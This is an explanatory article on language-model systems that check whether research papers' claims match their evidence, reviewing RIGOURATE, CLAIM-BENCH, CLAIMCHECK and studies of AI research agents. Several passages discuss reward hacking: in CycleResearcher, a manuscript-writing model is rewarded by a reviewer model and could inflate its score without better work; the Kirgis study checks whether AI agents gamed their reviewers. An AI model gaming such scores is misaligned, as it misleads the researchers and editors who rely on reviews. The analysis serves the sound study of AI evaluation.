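# Language-model reviewers that check whether a paper's claims match its evidence

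## Claims, evidence and overclaiming

A language-model reviewer is a program that uses a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, to evaluate research papers. According to the survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), these models began to write credible reviews of whole manuscripts around 2023. Researchers have since also given them the narrower task of comparing a paper's claims about its findings with the results it reports.

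Here, a claim is a sentence in which authors assert their own finding, contribution or conclusion. Background sentences and summaries of other people's work do not count. The evidence for a claim is anything in the same paper that bears on it, including results, tables, figures, proofs and the description of the methods. An overclaim is a claim stated more strongly or broadly than this evidence supports.

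An overclaim need not be false. *RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) observes that overstated claims are rarely outright wrong, and it grades overstatement on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of sorting claims into true and false. Even if a later experiment confirms a claim, it was still an overclaim when it was published if the paper did not have enough evidence for it.

### Four sentences about one experiment

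An invented example from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers intend, shows how much the wording of a claim can matter. A team fine-tunes a language model, which means training it further on a small, specialised set of examples, in this case dangerously bad answers to questions about car repair. The team then asks the model 100 questions unrelated to cars, and it gives harmful answers to 20 of them. A control model, fine-tuned in the same way on good car-repair answers, gives a harmful answer to 1 of the same 100.

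The team might put any of these sentences in its abstract:

- "The rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 20%."
- "Fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful."
- "The model has acquired a harmful goal."
- "This is the first demonstration of the effect."

The sentence about rates is a result claim, which means it restates a measurement. To check it, a reader needs the counts, the list of questions and the rule for deciding that an answer was harmful. The word "rose" is slightly inaccurate, since the 1% belongs to a different model. With only 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 20% runs from about 13% to 29%. But chance alone would produce a gap as wide as 20 against 1 less than once in 10,000 tries, so the claim is well supported.

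"Fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful" is a scope claim, meaning that it concerns how widely a result holds beyond the cases tested. The team tested one model, one set of examples and one training run. The confidence interval above accounts only for chance in which questions were asked. A second run with a different random starting point might give 5% or 40%. To support the claim, the team would have to repeat the experiment on models of several sizes from several developers, with bad advice on other subjects, and more than once each time. "Makes models harmful" also omits the fact that 80 of the 100 answers were fine. The team could instead keep the experiments as they are and write that fine-tuning this model on these answers raised its rate of harmful answers. Any overclaim can be fixed by adding evidence or weakening the sentence, and weakening the sentence is nearly always less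 work.

The sentence about a harmful goal is an interpretive claim, a claim about what a result means or what caused it. It is hard to support because three other explanations fit the result, 20 harmful answers out of 100, about as well as a harmful goal does. The model may have learned to answer carelessly, which does damage when the question is about medicine but not when it is about poetry. It may be imitating the sort of person who gives bad advice. Or whoever graded the answers may have marked sloppy ones as harmful.

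Suppose a second team now reruns the experiment and gets 19 against 2. The result claim has more behind it than before. The harmful-goal claim stands exactly where it stood, and Bayes' rule gives the reason:

odds after the new result = odds before it × (probability of the result if the model has a harmful goal ÷ probability of the result if it has a careless habit)

If both explanations make roughly 20 harmful answers likely, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and repeating the work does not change the odds. To change them, the team needs an experiment for which the explanations predict different outcomes. It could give the model a multi-step task in which the model can do harm only by working around an obstacle. A model with a harmful goal should tend to look for a way around it, while a merely careless model should not. Even then, the result would favour one of these explanations without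 ruling out a third that nobody had thought of.

Sentences in papers often combine these kinds of claim. For example, "Fine-tuning gives models harmful goals" is both a scope claim and an interpretive claim, so a checker that returns a single verdict has to select one of the two to judge.

### Inside the paper and outside it

No table in a paper can support the claim "this is the first demonstration of the effect". Checking it requires a literature search, because the evidence is in other papers. A reader who has only the PDF can see little more than whether the paper discusses related work.

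James and colleagues make the same distinction between two kinds of checking. They note that most automated checking of scientific statements compares a statement with outside sources, often only the abstracts of other papers, which may themselves overstate. Their own system searches the body of the paper for evidence that supports its claims. The two checks can give different results. If a team reports its own data accurately but larger studies point the other way, it has not overclaimed in the sense used here. Overclaiming means asserting something that the team's own experiment could not have shown, even if the whole field already knows it to be true.

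### Claim checkers, automated reviewers and their scores

A claim checker is a language-model system that judges individual claims against evidence. Given the harmful-goal sentence and the team's results, it should return something like "unsupported: the results do not separate a goal from other explanations". An automated reviewer writes a review of the whole paper, usually with scores for qualities such as soundness and originality. Wu and colleagues describe several ways to build one. Some developers fine-tune a model on past reviews, as with OpenReviewer, which used 79,000. Others split the work among several copies of a model, so that one criticises the experiments and another the clarity of the writing. An automated reviewer may well notice an overclaim, but the complaint can appear low in a long list and have no effect on the score, so a good score is weak evidence that the paper's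 claims hold.

Testing either kind of system requires knowing some of the right answers. One way to know them is to use planted errors, which are faults that researchers put into a paper on purpose. Recall is the share of known problems that a checker finds, so if a paper contains ten known overclaims and the checker reports six of them, recall is 60%. A false alarm is a reported problem that isn't real. Recall means little without the number of false alarms, because a checker that flags every sentence has a recall of 100%.

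When the errors weren't planted, researchers usually compare the system with human raters, but raw agreement can be misleadingly high. Two people who each label 90% of sentences "sound" at random will agree on about 82% of them. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this chance agreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. If raters disagree on 20% of sentences where chance would give 50%, alpha is 0.6. Alpha measures only agreement, so raters who miss the same errors can still have a high alpha.

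Claim checkers and automated reviewers are both LLM judges, which are language models that grade another system's output. Developers can also use the grades as a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase. Wu and colleagues describe one such system, CycleResearcher, in which a model that writes manuscripts gets its reward from a second model that imitates human review scores. This arrangement risks reward hacking, which means raising the score without improving what the score was meant to measure. For example, the fine-tuning team's paper could earn a higher score because someone made the abstract sound more confident, rather than because someone ran three more models.

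To test whether a reviewer responds to a paper's claims or to its style, researchers use a content-preserving rewrite, which changes the wording but keeps the reported results. If the rewrite changes "has acquired a harmful goal" to "gave more harmful answers", the claim has changed, so the reviewer should change its verdict. If the rewrite only makes the prose smoother and more confident, a higher score is a fault in the reviewer.

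### More papers than careful readers

Conferences do most of the peer review in machine learning, and their submissions have grown fast. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for the main track of its 2026 conference, and roughly 23,000 stayed in review, nearly twice the number of the year before (AAAI, 2026). To keep up, the organisers expanded the committee to over 28,000 people, almost three times its previous size, and added one machine-written review for each paper. According to the fact sheet from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), its submissions rose by 68% in a year, from 11,603 to 19,525, while its number of reviewers rose by only 18%, from 18,325 to 21,674.

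Headcounts understate the shortage of expert reviewers, because a conference can triple its committee in a year but not the number of experts. ICLR observed, when explaining its submission rules for 2027, that expert review "requires a lot of experts" and that researchers at the very start of their careers may miss common mistakes in experimental design. But Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that early-career researchers do much of the reviewing, unpaid. Checking a scope claim or an interpretive claim takes the expertise that is in short supply, since the reader has to think of a model that the team did not test or an explanation it did not rule out.

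Many reviewers already use language models, some without permission. Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, reports on an experiment at ICML 2026 in which the organisers assigned reviewers to different rules for using these models. In a survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under a complete ban said they had used one anyway.

Some of the growth in papers comes from AI. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that the preprint repository arXiv received 40,363 papers in September 2026 and then limited each submitter to two a month. The article attributes the surge to the ease of producing papers with AI. AI agents (language models that plan, run code and use tools over long periods) now carry out whole studies as well as writing up human work, and someone has to judge the conclusions of those studies.

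In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how good those conclusions are. They took two papers that were under submission to NeurIPS and not yet public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for computing. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model has drifted from what it was given before. The original authors then graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

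They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had managed all the engineering but failed on judgement. In the drift study, the agent tried a handful of signals from inside the prediction model, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called this "a huge leap". In the terms above, the agent had evidence for a result claim (these signals failed) but published a scope claim (no signal will succeed).

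The agents also had AI reviewers, which caught the problem. One objected that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's criticism. But the agents gave this objection about as much weight as the many lesser ones that came with it. When reviewers questioned the soundness of their work, the agents took the easier option of narrowing claims and adding caveats, and kept the same research plan. David Africa, the other human reviewer, found the personas paper so heavily hedged that he often could not tell what the agent had done. A paper's claims can therefore match its evidence even when the paper has very little value, and anyone who wants to reward that match will have to account for this.

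The sample was small, with only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. A repeat of the drift study with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

Kirgis and colleagues also raise the possibility of using AI reviews for training, since a judge that could reliably tell good research from bad could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning (training on a reward signal). Over fifteen rounds of revision, the agents' own review process never recommended acceptance, but both papers deserved rejection, so a judge that rejects everything would have looked just as good. One outside tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, did recommend accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their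 final reports. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking, which they would have defined as a paper that deceives the reviewer into giving a high score to a marketable but unsupported result. If anything, the agents gave up their most marketable claims too readily, but nobody was training them to raise the reviewer's score.

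## RIGOURATE: scoring how far a claim exceeds its evidence

James and colleagues built RIGOURATE to assess only overclaiming. For each claim in a paper's abstract or introduction, one model retrieves support from the rest of the paper. A second model then scores the claim from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated) and gives a short justification. They trained both models on a dataset they made for the purpose, with nearly all of its labels supplied by other language models. The paper appeared in July 2026 in the *Findings* of the Association for Computational Linguistics, after a preprint in January.

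### Making the labels

The papers came from OpenReview, a website that hosts conference submissions and their reviews. To reduce the effect of any one reviewer's taste, James and colleagues kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. They also dropped papers whose PDFs their software could not parse. That left 872 papers, 659 from ICLR and 213 from NeurIPS.

Eight open-weight language models then acted as annotators, the largest of which was OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Three accept only text, and the other five also accept images.

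To find the claims, the team first used a program to split each abstract and introduction into sentences. The models then classified each sentence, by majority vote, as one of the authors' own claims or not. This produced 10,641 claims, or about 12 per paper, though the preprint's counts for training, development and test add up to 10,568. When the team checked 200 sentences by hand, the models had classified over 98% correctly.

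The models next searched the body of the paper for evidence. They read it in short passages, because retrieval gets worse in long texts, and answered with sentence numbers, which kept them from inventing quotations. The five vision models also judged each table and figure. In a manual check of 100 claim-evidence pairs, accuracy was over 91%.

The result was 285,399 supporting items, about 27 per claim. The number is high partly because the instructions count background information as support, along with results and conclusions. The instructions do not call for sentences that weaken the claim. For the car-repair team's claim that "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful", a table showing the rise in harmful answers would count as support, but a remark that a second model showed no such rise might not. If that remark were left out, the scorer would judge the claim without the most important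 evidence against it.

Finally, each model read a claim with its evidence and gave it an overstatement score. The instructions define overclaiming as exaggerated wording, but the models were also instructed to look for insufficient experiments and missing limitations. Each model scored the claim once from the paper alone and once more with each peer review, so a training claim has about 25 scores. James and colleagues kept all of these scores for training because people can reasonably differ about how overstated a claim is. For the development and test claims, they used the average score as the correct answer.

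### What the peer reviews change

The reviews were meant to supply expertise that language models often lack. If a reviewer complained that a paper used only one dataset, a model that read the complaint should give a higher overstatement score to a claim about datasets in general. The model was instructed to use such points without mentioning the review. The finished scorer sees no reviews, so it has to infer from the claim and the evidence what an expert would object to.

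The reviews changed the scores little, raising them by 0.028 on average (median 0.005). Scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79. With reviews, 51.0% of scores went up and 32.6% went down.

Of the scores that began below 0.3, 73% rose, and of those that began above 0.7, 79% fell. James and colleagues interpret this as calibration, with the reviews correcting scores that were too low or too high. But useless reviews could produce the same pattern, because a language model's score varies somewhat whenever its prompt changes, and unusually low or high scores tend to move back toward the average on a second try (regression to the mean). The team could have tested this by rescoring each claim with a review of a different paper, but it reports no such control.

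The reviews also raised the average correlation between the eight models' scores by 10.5%. This is weak evidence that the scores became more accurate, because models given the same reviews will agree more even if the reviews are wrong.

### Training the retriever and the scorer

The retriever is a reranker, a model that sorts passages by their relevance to a claim. James and colleagues tested ten rerankers without further training and then fine-tuned three. The best fine-tuned model was Qwen3-Reranker-8B. Fine-tuning raised the share of supporting passages it placed in its top 20 from 41.5% to 48.3%. Its mean average precision, which is higher when supporting passages rank ahead of the others, rose from 45.9 to 54.2 out of 100. Without fine-tuning, the best reranker on that measure was the much smaller E2Rank-0.6B, which scored 47.6.

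A claim in the test set has about 58 candidate passages on average, of which 23 count as support. If the rerankers sorted exactly these lists, a random order would put about a third of the supporting passages in the top 20. By that baseline, fine-tuning roughly doubled the model's lead over chance, but the retriever still left about half of the supporting passages out of its top 20, partly because 23 passages cannot fit into 20 places.

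For the scorer, the main measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which compares the predicted scores with the labels:

CCC = 2 × covariance ÷ (variance of predictions + variance of labels + (difference between their means)²)

The CCC equals 1 only if every prediction matches its label. A scorer that rated every claim 0.3 too high could still have an ordinary correlation of 1, but its CCC would be lower because its mean prediction would differ from the mean label. The table shows results for the strongest models without fine-tuning and the best fine-tuned model.

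| Scorer | CCC | Average error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (text only), untrained | 0.463 | 0.201 | 0.544 |
| GPT-5-mini (high reasoning effort), untrained | 0.493 | 0.204 | 0.587 |
| Ovis2-34B, untrained | 0.493 | 0.154 | 0.509 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 0.323 | 0.237 | 0.428 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on text | 0.529 | 0.156 | 0.593 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, fine-tuned on text and images | 0.578 | 0.153 | 0.649 |

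Fine-tuning raised one small model's score from well below GPT-5-mini's to clearly above it. It also improved two other small models, InternVL3.5-8B from 0.106 to 0.479 and LLaVA-OV-1.5-8B from 0.088 to 0.317, but both still scored below GPT-5-mini.

Part of the gain may come from learning how the annotators used the scale, which a model without fine-tuning must infer from its instructions. This cannot explain the whole gain, because the correlation also rose, and uniformly shifting or stretching the scale does not change correlation. On average error, though, the best fine-tuned model only ties with Ovis2-34B, which was not fine-tuned. An error of 0.153 is also hard to judge because the comparison lacks the simplest baseline, a program that gives every claim the average score. GPT-5-mini is a small model from August 2025, so beating it does not show that fine-tuning beats the best models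 available.

### One claim in four wordings

James and colleagues demonstrate the scorer on a 2023 paper by Chenghao Xiao, who also helped create RIGOURATE, and two co-authors. The paper is about embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words and sentences, which can be pictured as points in space. Contrastive learning is a kind of training that moves the points for texts with similar meanings closer together and pushes others apart. The paper's measurements suggest that this training moves the points towards the origin, where every number is zero.

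The team wrote variants of a claim in this paper by hand and kept the evidence the same for each. The boldest, "We formally prove that contrastive learning induces embeddings to converge at the origin," scored 0.85. The scorer's justification was that "formally prove" implies a mathematical proof, whereas the evidence consists of measurements, plots and correlations. The most cautious variant, that observations suggest the movement is one of several dynamics at work, scored 0.1.

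Both verdicts are sensible, but a scorer that reacted only to strong words would have reached them too. Ruling this out would require keeping the sentence and changing the evidence. For example, "formally prove" should score close to 0 when the paper does contain a proof. The case study varies only the wording. The main results also don't include a scorer given only the claim, which would show how much of the score comes from the wording. Some of it probably does, since James and colleagues find that claims with higher overstatement scores contain more words like "guaranteed" and "completely". The evidence seems to matter as well, because giving the scorer the figures and tables as images raised its CCC from 0.529 to 0.578.

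The scores for the two middle variants are harder to defend. One variant, that the embeddings show a consistent inward movement which "clarifies under-represented regions", scored 0.6. The other, that the space is directed towards the origin, with more areas "now better defined", scored 0.2. The word "consistent" accounts for some of the difference, but the statements about regions are nearly the same. The scorer rejected the first for lack of direct support and accepted the second on the grounds that the evidence showed "better-defined areas". But in one of the retrieved passages Xiao and his co-authors simply assert that the space becomes more defined, so the scorer seems to have counted their interpretation as evidence for itself.

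The judge prompt in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) guards against this mistake by specifying that only results and facts count as evidence, and that a passage repeating the authors' own judgment does not support that judgment. It also replaces the single score with five labels: supported, overstated, contradicted, interpretation and not covered.

Labels like these give an author more to act on than a score does. The car-repair team might get 0.7 both for "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful" and for "the model has acquired a harmful goal", but the first claim needs tests on more models and the second needs a different experiment. RIGOURATE's written justification may explain this difference, which the score doesn't show. A score can, however, distinguish a claim that goes slightly too far from one that goes much too far, which a single "overstated" label cannot do.

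### How good the labels are

All the scoring results measure agreement with labels that language models wrote. The evidence that those labels match human judgment comes from one small check. Two evaluators with PhD-level knowledge of the field each rated 30 claims, with their evidence, from 1 to 5. James and colleagues divided the automatic scores into five equal bands and compared them with the human ratings. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.62, which they call substantial. But Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended an alpha of at least 0.8, or 0.667 for tentative conclusions.

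The raters judged thirty claims, about 0.3% of the dataset. If alpha varies between samples roughly as a correlation does, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. The team also picked claims from across the full range of scores, which makes agreement easier than if all the claims were middling. The raters saw only the evidence that the models had selected, so if the models missed a sentence that undercut a claim, the raters would probably miss it too.

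The most important missing figure is the alpha for how well the two people agreed with each other. The automatic scores are about as good as a third person's if that alpha was 0.65, but much worse if it was 0.9.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes one established way to make this comparison. The test requires at least three human raters and 50 to 100 items. It leaves out one rater at a time and checks whether the model or that rater comes closer to the others' ratings. To pass, the model has to win against at least half of the raters, with some allowance for its lower cost. With only two raters, each comparison would use a single person's ratings, quirks included, as the standard.

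*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) is a newer version that doesn't require the same people to rate every item. It takes three human ratings of each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement falls. By default, the test allows disagreement to grow by at most 10%. About 100 items are often enough. Under the paper's standard prompt, the model passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, so it isn't safe to assume that RIGOURATE's labels would pass.

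A check of that size would cost only about £600. James and colleagues paid their raters £20 an hour for up to three hours, and at that pace three people could each rate 100 claims in about ten hours. Passing the check would not rule out errors that people and models share.

Because the annotators were models, the experiment by James and colleagues shows that a small model can learn to predict the average score given by eight other models. This is a narrower result than their conclusion that overstatement detection is learnable. One of the eight, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, belongs to the same family as the best scorer. If the eight share a bias, such as rating claims as more overstated whenever they contain the word "consistent", the scorer will learn it and its CCC will go up.

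The human check covered only the labels, so it did not measure how well the scorer agrees with people. The scorer's correlation with the labels is 0.65, and the labels' agreement with people is 0.62. If the two sets of errors are unrelated, the scorer's correlation with people would be roughly 0.65 × 0.62, or 0.40.

To test whether any one of its eight models had too much influence, RIGOURATE removed each in turn. Each removal changed the average score by less than 0.02. For the choice of claims, the majority vote of the remaining seven agreed with the vote of all eight at an alpha of at least 0.98. But the two votes share seven models, so high agreement is almost guaranteed. The comparison also cannot reveal a mistake that most of the models make.

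It also doesn't show how much the individual models disagreed about a given claim. An average of 0.5 could mean that all eight models scored the claim 0.5, or that four scored it 0 and four scored it 1. Judges can disagree a good deal about overclaiming. In *K-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on real scientific requests, three judges assessed each of 1,602 runs. At least one judge marked overclaiming in 54.4% of the runs, at least two in 26.9%, and all three in 12.9%. These shares imply an alpha of about 0.36.

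Keeping only papers with unanimous scores probably makes the task look easier than it is. Human reviewers often disagree, and when one finds the experiments convincing and another does not, the dispute may be about whether the claims match the evidence. An editor would most want help with those papers, but RIGOURATE has no results for them. Agreement on the overall score also does not guarantee agreement about the claims, since three reviewers can all give a 5 for different reasons.

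The team was more careful about the split between training and testing. It kept all of a paper's claims in the same split and left NeurIPS papers out of training, so every test paper was new to the scorer and some came from a conference it had not trained on. The results are reasonable evidence that the scorer carries over from one machine-learning conference to another. James and colleagues acknowledge that the system may need adapting for other fields, where styles of writing and evidence differ.

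RIGOURATE also cautions that its score does not measure a paper's overall quality, and that people could misuse the tool, which is meant to aid peer review, not replace it. A high score should be a reason to read the paper more closely, not to reject it. Using the score as a training reward would skip that closer reading.

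## CLAIM-BENCH and CLAIMCHECK: linking claims to evidence and to criticism

RIGOURATE produces its score in three steps, and an error in any of them can make the score wrong. Extraction finds the sentences in which authors make their own claims, linking connects each claim to the passages that bear on it, and verification decides whether those passages support the claim. With the car-repair paper, a checker could miss the sentence "fine-tuning of this kind makes models harmful". It could link the sentence to a paragraph about training costs instead of the table of harmful answers. Or it could read the right table but fail to account for the fact that it covers only one model.

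Two benchmarks measure these steps separately. *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced CLAIM-BENCH, which tests extraction and linking. *CLAIMCHECK* (Ou, Walden and colleagues, 2025) uses complaints that human reviewers made about real papers to test whether a model can link a complaint to the sentence it disputes, and whether it can write a good complaint itself.

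### Marking claims and evidence by hand

Four PhD students built the CLAIM-BENCH dataset from 100 AI papers, mostly avoiding long or heavily mathematical ones. They used a custom tool to highlight each claim in the PDF and attach evidence to it. A claim had to be specific and testable, report something new and take a clear position. Evidence could support or contradict the claim, but it could not come from the abstract or introduction, where authors often just restate it.

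Javaji and colleagues illustrate the method with the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The claim "Experiments on two machine translation tasks show these models to be superior in quality" appears on the first page. The evidence is two sentences on page 8 that give the model's scores for translating English into German and French.

The students produced 346 annotations, averaging 3.3 claims per paper, compared with about 12 in RIGOURATE. Their instructions were to include minor claims, but they seem to have marked mainly the central ones.

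A different group then annotated 30 of the papers again. Javaji and colleagues compared the two sets using F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of the returned passages that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Agreement between the annotators, measured by F1, was 0.755 for claims, 0.659 for evidence and 0.617 for the links between them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.66 for claims but only 0.30 for evidence. Javaji and colleagues attribute the low figure partly to the rarity of evidence sentences, but rarity alone should not make kappa so much lower than F1. In their worked example, two annotators marked 5 and 6 sentences out of 667 and had 4 in common, which gives a kappa of 0.72 and an F1 of 0.73. A likelier explanation is that F1 counted overlapping passages as matches, while kappa required the same sentences. Either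 way, two people who read the same paper often chose different evidence, which limits how well any model can score.

### One prompt or several

Javaji and colleagues tested six models in three ways. In the single-pass method, the model extracts all the claims, evidence and conclusions in response to one prompt. The three-pass method uses separate prompts for the claims, evidence and conclusions, in that order. In the one-by-one method, the model also extracts the claims first, but then searches the whole paper again, once for each claim.

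Searching claim by claim found far more claim-evidence pairs than a single pass. The count rose from 145 to 659 for Llama 70B and from 250 to 639 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The three-pass method had mixed results, and Claude's count fell to 174. Searching claim by claim also helped with long papers. Llama's single-pass recall dropped from about 0.60 on short papers to 0.40 on papers of at least 20,000 tokens (word fragments), while its claim-by-claim recall stayed near 0.77.

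Some of this gain may come from the wording of the prompts. The single-pass prompt tells the model to ignore claims in the abstract and to list only claims backed by concrete evidence. The prompts for the other two methods include neither condition. The second condition would be a serious flaw in a tool for finding overclaims, because a model that followed it would leave out every claim the paper had no evidence for.

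The table shows each model's best results across the three methods, with the human annotators' agreement for comparison.

| | Claims: precision | Claims: recall | Claims: F1 | Evidence: precision | Evidence: recall | Evidence: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
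| Llama 70B | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Human annotators | – | – | 0.76 | – | – | 0.66 |

Small differences in this table mean little. Some of the F1 scores do not match the precision and recall beside them. For example, GPT-4-Turbo's precision and recall of 0.66 and 0.57 for claims should give an F1 of 0.61, but the table lists 0.56.

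At these settings the models missed between 31% and 51% of the evidence that the students had marked, and the students had not marked most of what the models returned. The resulting low precision overstates the models' errors, because the students attached about one passage to each claim, whereas RIGOURATE's models found about 27 supporting items. A model that returned three relevant results where a student had picked one would get a precision of 0.33 without making any real mistake. Missed evidence is more worrying, because the missing passage may be the one that limits the claim.

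The benchmark paper's abstract slightly overclaims when it states that closed models like GPT-4 and Claude "consistently outperform" open ones. Llama, an open model, beat GPT-4-Turbo at finding claims (0.58 against 0.56) and Claude at finding evidence (0.45 against 0.42). To catch this, a claim checker would need to compare one sentence in the abstract with one table.

CLAIM-BENCH provides much less information about verification, despite the paper's title. The prompts also required each model to judge whether the evidence justified the claim, but Javaji and colleagues give no accuracy for those judgments in their preprint. They also don't score the models' links directly, although they did score the annotators' links. Instead, they report how many links each model made and how many sentences lay between claim and evidence. Some links span more than 2,200 sentences, more than a 20-page paper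 is likely to contain, so a few of these distances may result from errors in how the software split the text.

### From a reviewer's complaint to the disputed sentence

Ou and colleagues used reviews of papers that NeurIPS had rejected in 2023 and 2024. They chose rejected papers because only the final version of an accepted paper is public, and the authors may already have fixed what the reviewers complained about. From 1,575 reviews they kept those containing words such as "overclaim", "unsupported" or "convincing", then narrowed these to reviews of papers on language processing, the annotators' field. This left 60 reviews of 41 papers. They also collected 56 other papers that the reviewers had cited.

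Six of the researchers, five of them PhD students, did the annotation. They first highlighted each passage in the reviews that disputed something the paper claimed, and found 168 of these weaknesses. For each weakness, they then looked for the disputed claim in a list that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper, and added it by hand if it was missing. They counted a claim only if the weakness clearly disputed its truth or accuracy, without relying on any other claim to make the connection.

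An example in the instructions by Ou and colleagues shows how fine this distinction can be. A reviewer complains that a paper claims its method makes a model robust to realistic noise, although it tested only artificial or heavily simplified noise. The paper also says that the method helped on the two datasets tested. The complaint applies to the first statement, a scope claim, but not to the second, a result claim that is still true. A checker that linked the complaint to the result claim would therefore criticise a correct statement.

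The annotators found a disputed claim for 120 of the 168 weaknesses. They found none for the other 48, and some of the reviewers who wrote those may have been objecting to something the authors had not claimed.

The annotators then gave each weakness three kinds of label. The validity label, which Ou and colleagues call agreement, runs from 1 (the criticism makes no sense) to 5 (the authors would have to heavily revise or drop the claim). The objectivity label runs from 1 (almost entirely a matter of taste) to 5 (almost entirely a matter of fact). The type label can be insufficient evidence, contradictory evidence, novelty, clarity, related work or other, and a weakness can have several. The annotators used "insufficient evidence", the type closest to overclaiming, 89 times, far more than any other.

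In a pilot, five annotators labelled the same five reviews. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.78 for novelty and 0.45 for insufficient evidence, but only 0.18 for contradictory evidence and 0 for clarity. It was below 0.2 for validity and objectivity. So the experts could often agree on what a reviewer was complaining about, but hardly at all on whether the reviewer was right. In the main dataset, only one person labelled each weakness, so a model's score measures agreement with that person.

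### One disputed claim through the three tasks

One of the rejected papers claimed that a combination of "text splitting and iterated calls" had "proven itself to perform the best". A reviewer quoted the sentence, gave its line number (146) and asked what empirical results could support it.

In the first task, the model receives a complaint like this one, the paper and the list of extracted claims, and must pick up to three claims that the complaint disputes. This case is easy because the reviewer quoted the sentence. A claim that text splitting helps on its own would be relevant but wrong. Most reviewers give fewer clues. In the five trial reviews, the human annotators matched one another's choices with an F1 of only 0.285, and GPT-4o came fairly close with 0.233. With partial credit for similar wording, people scored 0.458 and GPT-4o 0.432. On the main dataset, o1, an early OpenAI reasoning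 model, did best with 0.231, although it had been among the worst in the trial. These scores are low mostly because the task has no clear right answer. Authors tend to make the same claim in several places, and two careful readers may pick different sentences.

The second task is to label the complaint and, if necessary, sharpen it. By the definitions above, the complaint about line 146 is one of insufficient evidence. Models were good at this kind of labelling, and o1 reached an alpha of 0.71 for insufficient evidence and 0.95 for novelty. Ou and colleagues point out that the wording of a complaint often reveals its label, since a reviewer who doubts a method's novelty will usually use the word "novel". The models did much worse on validity, where the highest alpha was 0.27. Validity depends on what is in the paper, so the reviewer's wording helps less.

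GPT-4o's attempt to sharpen the complaint made it worse. The reviewer asked what evidence there was, but GPT-4o's version asserts that the paper has none, a stronger statement that needs more support. It also removes the line number and quotation marks, so the authors would have more trouble finding the sentence. It suggests a comparison with "other methods", when the obvious test of the paper's claim is to compare the combination with text splitting alone and with iterated calls alone.

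Two human judges compared 20 such rewrites from each model with the originals, without knowing which was which. They rated most of GPT-4o's and Gemini 2.0 Flash's rewrites no better or worse than the originals. Rewrites by o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, were more specific in 30% of judgments and less specific in 7.5%, but changed the meaning in another 17.5%. For o1, the judges preferred the human version slightly more often than the rewrite. Twenty examples are too few to rank the models.

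In the third task, verification, the model sees the claim and the paper but not the reviewer's complaint. It has to collect the relevant evidence, explain what is wrong with the claim and label the problem. For the claim on line 146, it should look for results from the method with neither improvement, with each one alone and with both. If it found results only for the combined version, a useful criticism would name the missing comparisons.

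The models tended to write much vaguer criticisms. Ou and colleagues quote one about a different paper, which objects to "a lack of precise evidence linking GSNR to controlling the generalization gap" (GSNR is the gradient signal-to-noise ratio). With the nouns changed, this would fit almost any claim, and it does not identify the missing experiment. In some cases the model made the more basic mistake of writing that the paper did not discuss the claim at all.

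Ou and colleagues scored this task by having GPT-4o compare each model's criticism with the human reviewer's. GPT-4o classified more than 80% of the models' criticisms as being about a different problem. The table gives the main results for each step. The human figures and the models' scores for finding the claim come from the five trial reviews, and the other scores come from the main dataset.

| | Finding the disputed claim (exact F1) | Labelling "insufficient evidence" with the complaint (alpha) | Same label without the complaint (alpha) | Own criticism same as or similar to the reviewer's |
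|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.285 | 0.446 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.233 | 0.525 | 0.046 | 18.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.192 | 0.629 | 0.234 | 14.1% |
| o3-mini | 0.129 | 0.672 | −0.066 | 19.5% |
| o1 | 0.144 | 0.706 | 0.087 | 16.7% |

### Where the models failed most

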